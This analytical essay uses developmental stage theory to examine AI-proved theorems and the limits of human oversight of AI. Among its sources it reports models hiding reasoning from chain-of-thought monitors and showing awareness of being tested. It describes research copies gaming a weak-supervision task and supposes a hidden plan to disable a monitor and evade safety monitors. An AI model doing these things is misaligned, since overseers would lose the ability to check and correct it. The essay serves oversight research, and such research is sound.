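On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains it with a two-by-two table of numbers, a and b above c and d. The determinant of the table is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, each has more than six billion terms. Mathematicians have fast shortcuts for the determinant, but the theorem shows that the permanent has none, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented, according to *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* on the Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна.

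Both theorems came with proofs for Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a formal argument follows from stated assumptions. OpenAI had released some of its October papers without this kind of check. The company withdrew three papers the next day and repaired 14 because of sign errors, according to *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

Lean's verdict does not depend on hierarchical order, because it checks a proof one small inference at a time. It would accept a long chain of routine steps as readily as a new way of coordinating theories. People can also accept its verdict without knowing how the proof works. When OpenAI proved that a theory in particle physics called Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined, five physicists checked that the roughly million-line Lean code matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory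 underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, much of what was missing was more work of the kind Balaban was already doing. More work of the same kind is horizontal complexity, so the proof may need no higher order than Balaban's own work.

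### How experts came to understand them

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. On the night of the release she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and called it "alien craziness". A code here is a way of writing a message with enough redundancy that a checker can detect most errors by reading a few symbols. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra what one component was for, the model answered by combining claims from across the paper.

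Moshkovitz then spent several weeks on the proof with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues, as well as Astra. Aaronson (2026) reports that by the end of October she probably understood it as well as anyone. She gave two talks on it in Berkeley and prepared a two-hour version for Austin, which covered existing ideas in the first hour and the new construction in the second. In her abstract, she calls the code "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard code that records the value of every linear combination of a message's symbols. She also picked out smaller ingredients that might be useful elsewhere, including a quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one.

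The construction seemed alien to her at first, but within a month she could describe it as a variation on something her colleagues knew. Scoring a work by how alien it seems is therefore risky. But her success does not show that the proof was within the human range all along. The experts had the finished proof, a certificate that it was correct, and a model to question. People with that much support might understand a proof one stage above anything they could produce.

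Other specialists have described what was still missing after the certificate. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) discusses an earlier OpenAI proof that extended Yuen's 2016 work. Yuen presumed the proof was correct and thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon. But he did not know why anyone would have tried this approach, whether it belonged to a broader theory, or what else it could prove. The OpenAI paper explained routine steps at length and introduced the crucial one late, without comment. A stage rater would need answers to much the same questions to judge which systems the proof combines and whether the combination is more than a lucky trick.

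Anthropic's documentation stated at release that no human mathematician had checked the proof of VP ≠ VNP, so Lean had verified the proof before any person could have judged its structure. *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, a Romanian news article about the November results, suggests that full understanding could take years.

### What order the proofs might have

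Mathematicians' published reactions discuss whether the proofs are correct, new and important, but don't assign the proofs a stage. The MHC manual lists dozens of areas in which researchers have ordered tasks, including algebra, physics problems and Beethoven's music, but not research proofs. Any order assigned to these two theorems therefore rests on argument, and the definitions allow at least two answers.

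One reason to call the Unique Games proof metasystematic is its form. As a proof of NP-hardness, it translates any case of a problem already known to be hard into a set of equations, so that good values for the equations would solve the original problem. This translation relates two kinds of system, as matching the chips to the jewellery does on a far smaller scale, and Moshkovitz explains the new code by showing where it fits into the translation. To confirm this reading, an analyst would have to show that the translation coordinates whole systems and that the proof needs that coordination. If the proof only applies familiar techniques many times over, it might instead be very long systematic work.

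Scoring the model's work as paradigmatic requires several metasystems and a new way of combining them. The metasystems exist, since coding theorists have frameworks for comparing codes and complexity theorists have them for comparing problems. But computer scientists have combined codes with hardness proofs since the 1990s. The model invented a new code within that combination, which is impressive but not obviously a new paradigm.

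The questions also came from people, Khot and Valiant, who had posed them decades earlier. By Commons and Richards's count, finding and answering a question is one order higher than only answering it. The model's task was therefore of a lower order than if it had also found the questions, but it could still be above metasystematic, because answering a posed question can require a new paradigm.

The results of late November may offer a better case. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that many of them share a framework built on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. On 24 November, OpenAI also proved exactly how fast the work of multiplying tables of numbers has to grow as the tables get larger, and found a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies.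 If one framework organises previously separate theories of these problems, it fits the definition of the paradigmatic order better than any single theorem does. Mathematicians would have to show that the framework connects those theories and is not just a tool used in each proof.

Waiting will help with that question, but later work that relies on the theorem may not be evidence about its proof. Complexity theorists had spent years working out what would follow if the Unique Games Conjecture were true, so many of the theorem's effects predate its proof. Other experts can also use a theorem without reading its proof. In a 1 November blog post, the computer scientists Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) discussed several recent AI results, stating that they assumed the proofs were correct. A scorer who wants evidence about the proof therefore has to count only later work that uses its methods, and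 decide how to treat such work when another AI system produced it.

VP ≠ VNP also shows that an order cannot be assigned to a theorem alone. According to РБК-Україна, the two companies released their proofs about six hours apart, and the proofs take different approaches. One proof could be metasystematic and the other paradigmatic, even though both settle the same question.

Comparing an AI proof with a human one might be more informative than scoring either alone. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat* (2026) also recounts that when rumours of the Unique Games proof spread in September, Minzer and two doctoral students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, rushed out a 95-page proof of the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, a related but weaker statement. Like the OpenAI model, they had constructed a new code. The AI theorem is stronger, but a stronger conclusion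 does not require more complex reasoning. Raters could compare how the two proofs use their codes, but they would almost certainly know who wrote which, since any specialist able to follow the arguments would recognise the theorems at once.

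## What a scale's ceiling means for human oversight of AI

People who oversee an AI system decide whether to rely on its work, correct it or shut it down. Stage theory suggests that they may eventually be unable to do this, because the system may come to reason at a stage above theirs. Oversight would then fail if it requires evaluating the system's reasoning and people cannot evaluate reasoning above their own stage.

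Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. Most of these methods either help people evaluate more than they could alone or let them oversee a system without following all of its reasoning.

### Whose stage matters

A system can be above its overseers without surpassing every human being. Commons and colleagues say in their scoring manual that people perform at different stages in different areas. An official who reasons at the systematic stage about budgets may reason at a lower stage about computer networks, and a system that performed at the metasystematic stage on network security would then be above that official. The system's owner could solve this problem by hiring a better-qualified overseer.

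Training overseers might be of limited help. Commons and colleagues write that some graduate students never get beyond systematic problem solving, regardless of training. They also suggest that each person's upper limit is almost entirely inherited, because identical twins with similar training do not seem to differ. But identical twins usually share a home and a school as well as their genes, so their similarity does not show that the limit is inherited. The manual also suggests that the cross-paradigmatic order may be the human limit. If so, choosing a different overseer would not help with a system above that limit, though nobody has shown that any system has reached it.

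Overseers may be able to evaluate reasoning slightly above their own stage. In the paraphrasing studies, people could restate moral arguments roughly one stage above those they produced. But Commons and colleagues cite work by Fischer showing that people who attempt a task above their stage perform below the stage they usually reach. If the same happens to overseers, those faced with reasoning far above their stage might also miss errors they would normally catch.

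### Overseeing a system without following its reasoning

Overseers can sometimes judge a system by its results. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that legislators can see whether a central bank has met its inflation target, and replace its leaders if it has not, without reproducing the bank's economic models.

Results are weaker evidence when failures are rare. Suppose a system causes serious harm on a fraction p of its tasks, independently each time. The chance of seeing no harm in n tasks is

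(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of serious harm per task is below 1 in 10,000, overseers would need to see about 30,000 tasks in a row without serious harm. That number is enough only if later tasks resemble the earlier ones and the harm appears quickly. Rost adds that a very capable system might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and might influence the measures people use to judge it.

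Another option is to restrict what a system may do. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores the drawbacks of this by imagining that ants have made humans serve them. A fungus begins to kill the colonies. If the humans may only answer questions, they can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infectious disease. If they may only take actions that ants recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot develop an antifungal. In both cases, many ants die of a disease that the humans could have prevented.

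The ant example shows that a restriction can exclude most of what makes a capable system useful. The ants lose those benefits but keep control, so the restriction may still work as oversight. The loss would probably be smaller for a gap of one stage than for the gap between ants and people. For example, a patient who could never have invented an antifungal can still understand what it is for and agree to take it.

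Overseers can also ask a system to break its work into steps that they or a program can check. This works well for mathematical proofs, as it did for the Lean-checked theorems of autumn 2026, because valid steps guarantee the conclusion. Checking each step of a plan doesn't guarantee that the whole plan is sound. For example, each transfer in a company's accounts may be legitimate while the transfers together hide a loss.

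In the MHC's scoring procedure, Commons and colleagues tell scorers to divide an interview into separate statements but to base the stage on the overall statement that coordinates them, because the simpler parts would distort the score. An overseer who checked an AI's plan only statement by statement would miss that coordination.

### Harms that show only in the reasoning

These alternatives leave out cases in which a system behaves acceptably for bad reasons. In another of Conitzer's examples, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they build enormous anteater farms, release the animals beside the colonies and spear them. To the ants, the humans seem to be defending the colony. The ants would object to the farms, but they can't ask about them because they have no concept of a farm.

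Overseers of language models can often look for such motives in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave three reasons why this is becoming less reliable. Models now mix reasoning with communication that the company has to supervise, which gives them an incentive to make what they write look acceptable. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can reason more without putting it into words.

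Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, acknowledged that stronger models can reason internally without showing it in the chain of thought, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. He also said that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what its chain of thought contained when asked to. He still thinks monitoring models can track specific misconduct, such as tampering with a test, if developers make the monitors more capable as the systems grow.

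Hidden reasoning is a different problem from reasoning that is too complex to understand. Rost calls hidden reasoning *opacity*, which better tools for reading a system's internal workings might solve. He calls excessive complexity *incomprehensibility*, which would remain even if people could see everything. Stage theory is relevant only to incomprehensibility. A system at any stage could deceive overseers with a simple, hidden plan to disable its monitor, and they would understand the plan at once if they found it.

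A complex plan can have a simple goal. Overseers who could not follow every detail of an attack on a bank might still recognise an instruction to send the money elsewhere. The oversight argument is strongest when the harm itself is hard to grasp, as when a series of sensible reforms gradually leaves a government unable to act without the AI system that proposed them.

### Experiments with weaker judges

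To find out whether weaker judges can supervise stronger performers, researchers mostly use tasks whose answers they already know. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. They measured the result by the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

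Here "supervisor" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from it, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct answers. If the supervisor is 60 per cent, the student 84 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered 0.8 of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. With the best method on language tasks, GPT-4 performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, which was above its supervisor but below its ceiling.

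Other early experiments used debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked questions about stories that the judges could not read in full. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent, and of model judges from 48 to 76 per cent. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate helped when the judge lacked a text that the debaters had, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

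Training models on human approval can also make their errors harder for people to catch. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models this way, then gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers. The training did not make the models more accurate, but people accepted wrong answers more often than before, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and gave models Elo ratings in four games. They then estimated how often a chain of oversight, in which each trusted model oversees a stronger one, would succeed across a total gap of 400 Elo points in general ability.

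| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding hidden liars | 13.5% |
| Finding deliberate flaws in computer code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The estimates were lower still for stronger systems. For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 9 per cent under the Elo formula. The differences between the games suggest that the success of oversight depends heavily on the task as well as the size of the gap.

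Anthropic returned to weak supervision in 2026, using nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as the researchers. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance gap between a small model and a larger one, and the copies recovered 97%. But the copies' method produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its own production models. Some copies also looked for shortcuts. One ignored the weak supervisor and relied on the most common answer to each problem, which was usually correct. Anthropic's researchers could recognise this as cheating because they understood both the problem and the shortcut.

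None of these experiments measured anyone's stage. Khan's judges lacked information, and could have answered for themselves if they had been given the rest of the story. The weak models in Burns's and Anthropic's experiments lacked skill and knowledge, while Engels's guards were worse at winning particular games. An overseer at a lower stage might have all the information, make few mistakes, and still not see how two systems fit together.

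The four-story problem would make a closer test. Researchers could choose people who reason systematically but not metasystematically on one version, then have two models debate which stories match in a new version. These people would judge the debate with all four stories available and no time limit. The researchers could then compare their accuracy with that of similar people who did not read a debate.

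If debate helped, one likely reason is that an honest debater could list which object in one story corresponds to which in another, and judges could check each match without having thought of the comparison themselves. This would be good evidence that support can bridge a gap of one stage when an answer can be checked quickly, but weaker evidence about arguments that can't be. Researchers could not run the same experiment above the human limit, because they would not know which debater was right.

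### Complexity and good values

Even if overseers could measure a system's stage perfectly, they would still need to know what it was trying to do. Commons and colleagues say that the MHC's highest stage represents success on the most complex tasks "rather than intellectual maturity". A tax adviser might notice that one country treats a payment as interest while another treats it as a dividend, so neither taxes it. To find this, she has to compare two whole tax systems, and the task has the same order of complexity whether she warns the tax authorities or helps a client avoid tax.

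Kohlberg held that later moral stages are more adequate as well as more complex, because they can settle conflicts that earlier stages cannot and their judgments look fair from the position of anyone in the dilemma. If he was right, a system that really judged at his highest stage would have better moral reasons than one at a lower stage. But his interviews assess how people justify a choice, and someone can give excellent reasons for keeping a promise and then break it.

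The MHC manual offers some support for a link between complexity and good values, because Commons and colleagues think people who respond in more complex ways are more likely to have considered many perspectives. People who can see a dispute from several sides may treat others more fairly, but the same ability helps a fraudster work out what a victim will believe.

Recent test results are ambiguous too. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The scores fall as the models get larger, which suggests that more capable models can behave better. But all four models came from one company, whose training methods may explain much of the pattern, and Kaplan warned that larger models are more aware of being tested.

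It is hard to predict how a model's awareness of being tested will affect its behavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to detect. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use, so such tests provide some evidence about conduct. They measure conduct, whereas stage instruments score an answer's complexity, which is further from what an overseer needs to know.

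A score is evidence of safety only if safe systems get it more often than unsafe ones. Suppose that 80 out of 100 systems are safe, and that 90 per cent of both the safe and the unsafe systems reach the top of a stage scale. Of the 90 systems at the top, 72 are safe, which is still 80 per cent, so a top score gives the overseer no evidence about whether a system is safe. If unsafe systems are better at writing what raters want, a top score could even count slightly against a system.

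A score below some limit does not show that a system is safe. The system may have answered below its ability, as Gemini 3.1 Pro may have done, or the scale may not measure anything higher. A system can also do serious harm without complex reasoning. One at a modest stage could delete a hospital's records if somebody gave it access to them.

### Limits on exceeding human ability

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed limiting AI by a different measure, its capability relative to people. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limiting superintelligence this way in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities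 grew.

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure, following an earlier proposal by Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

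OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports log-perplexity on the company's own computer code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also expects current methods of auditing models to work less well in that range. He wants developers to agree on a limit that they will not cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

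Unlike stage scales, perplexity has no top category and needs no rater. But it cannot fall below a certain floor, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. As models approach that floor, Pachocki expects small improvements in perplexity to correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

Next-token prediction is an odd measure of how far a system exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at it than even fairly small language models. Models had therefore passed people on this measure long before they could do most human work. The ceilings of developmental stage scales would hide how far a system had gone beyond the missing human reference point that these scales may seem to supply.

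Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems, writing code and behaving as they want.

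*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and IT之家 report that Kaplan compared OpenAI models using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. The same is true of a stage of performance, since a system may fail a harder task for reasons other than the task's complexity. A limit on how far AI may exceed people needs an upper bound on capability, which neither measure provides.

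Kaplan also sees drawbacks in how developers would respond to a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese news report, says he thinks companies could worsen their loss figures at almost no cost without making their models weaker. He also expects a limit on pretraining alone to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

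Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe an extreme way to cheat a perplexity limit. A company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, so any test text containing a Z would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly if it ended.

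They still support the proposal, because an imperfect limit would slow development and companies could improve the standard later. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how large the slowdown might be. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as the capability of the best such models (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75). If the same held at the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would, especially if companies focused entirely on training that the limit didn't restrict.

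According to Faisal, Kaplan would track overall capability after all training, how well models can evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies. Testing whether a model can evade its monitors bears more directly on oversight than a stage score does, because it tests the system and its overseers together. A more capable system could pass if its monitors had improved too. But what the designers can think of limits the test, since they can only count evasions they know about.

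Altman and Brockman similarly say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin notes, they do not say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

### Authority that people cannot follow

Rost argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar thinking ability. In the tradition of the philosopher John Rawls, for example, political power is legitimate only if its holders can justify it with reasons that citizens can assess. An AI system that made public decisions for reasons no human could understand would not meet this condition, even if its decisions had good results.

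Secret reasoning is a lesser problem than reasoning people cannot follow. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, but required warnings about its limitations. Judges could not inspect the program's reasoning because the company that made it treated the method as a trade secret. Anyone with a modest knowledge of statistics could probably have followed the method if it had been published. Rost observes that the court could not solve even this simpler problem, because it could not compel disclosure.

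A government might instead rely on the system's record. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority can be legitimate if people act on their own reasons better by following it than by deciding for themselves. Citizens then need to compare results rather than understand the system's arguments. Rost considers this the most promising route, but it works only if people can judge the results independently. And as the philosopher David Estlund argues, superior knowledge does not by itself give anyone a right to rule.

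Rost's most useful point is that safeguards may fail together. A secretive central bank can still have to answer to legislators who understand monetary policy and can replace its governor. Suppose three such checks each miss one serious error in ten. If they fail independently, one error in a thousand gets past all three. If they always fail together because they all depend on officials understanding the same reasoning, one in ten does.

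The conclusion that safeguards would fail under a "radical" gap in ability follows partly from Rost's definition of a radical gap as one large enough to undermine the safeguards that work for existing institutions. He explains why these safeguards might fail at the same time, but not how large the gap would have to be. A stage scale could not determine this size either, because officials might be able to oversee a system three stages above them in a field with clear results, but fail to oversee one a single stage above them in a field without clear results.

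Rost suggests having several systems check one another, though their errors may overlap. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Rost also suggests confining such a system to matters where people can judge the outcome. It might then manage a power grid, since anyone can see whether the lights stay on. It would not decide how much risk to leave to people a century from now, because nobody alive today could check the result.
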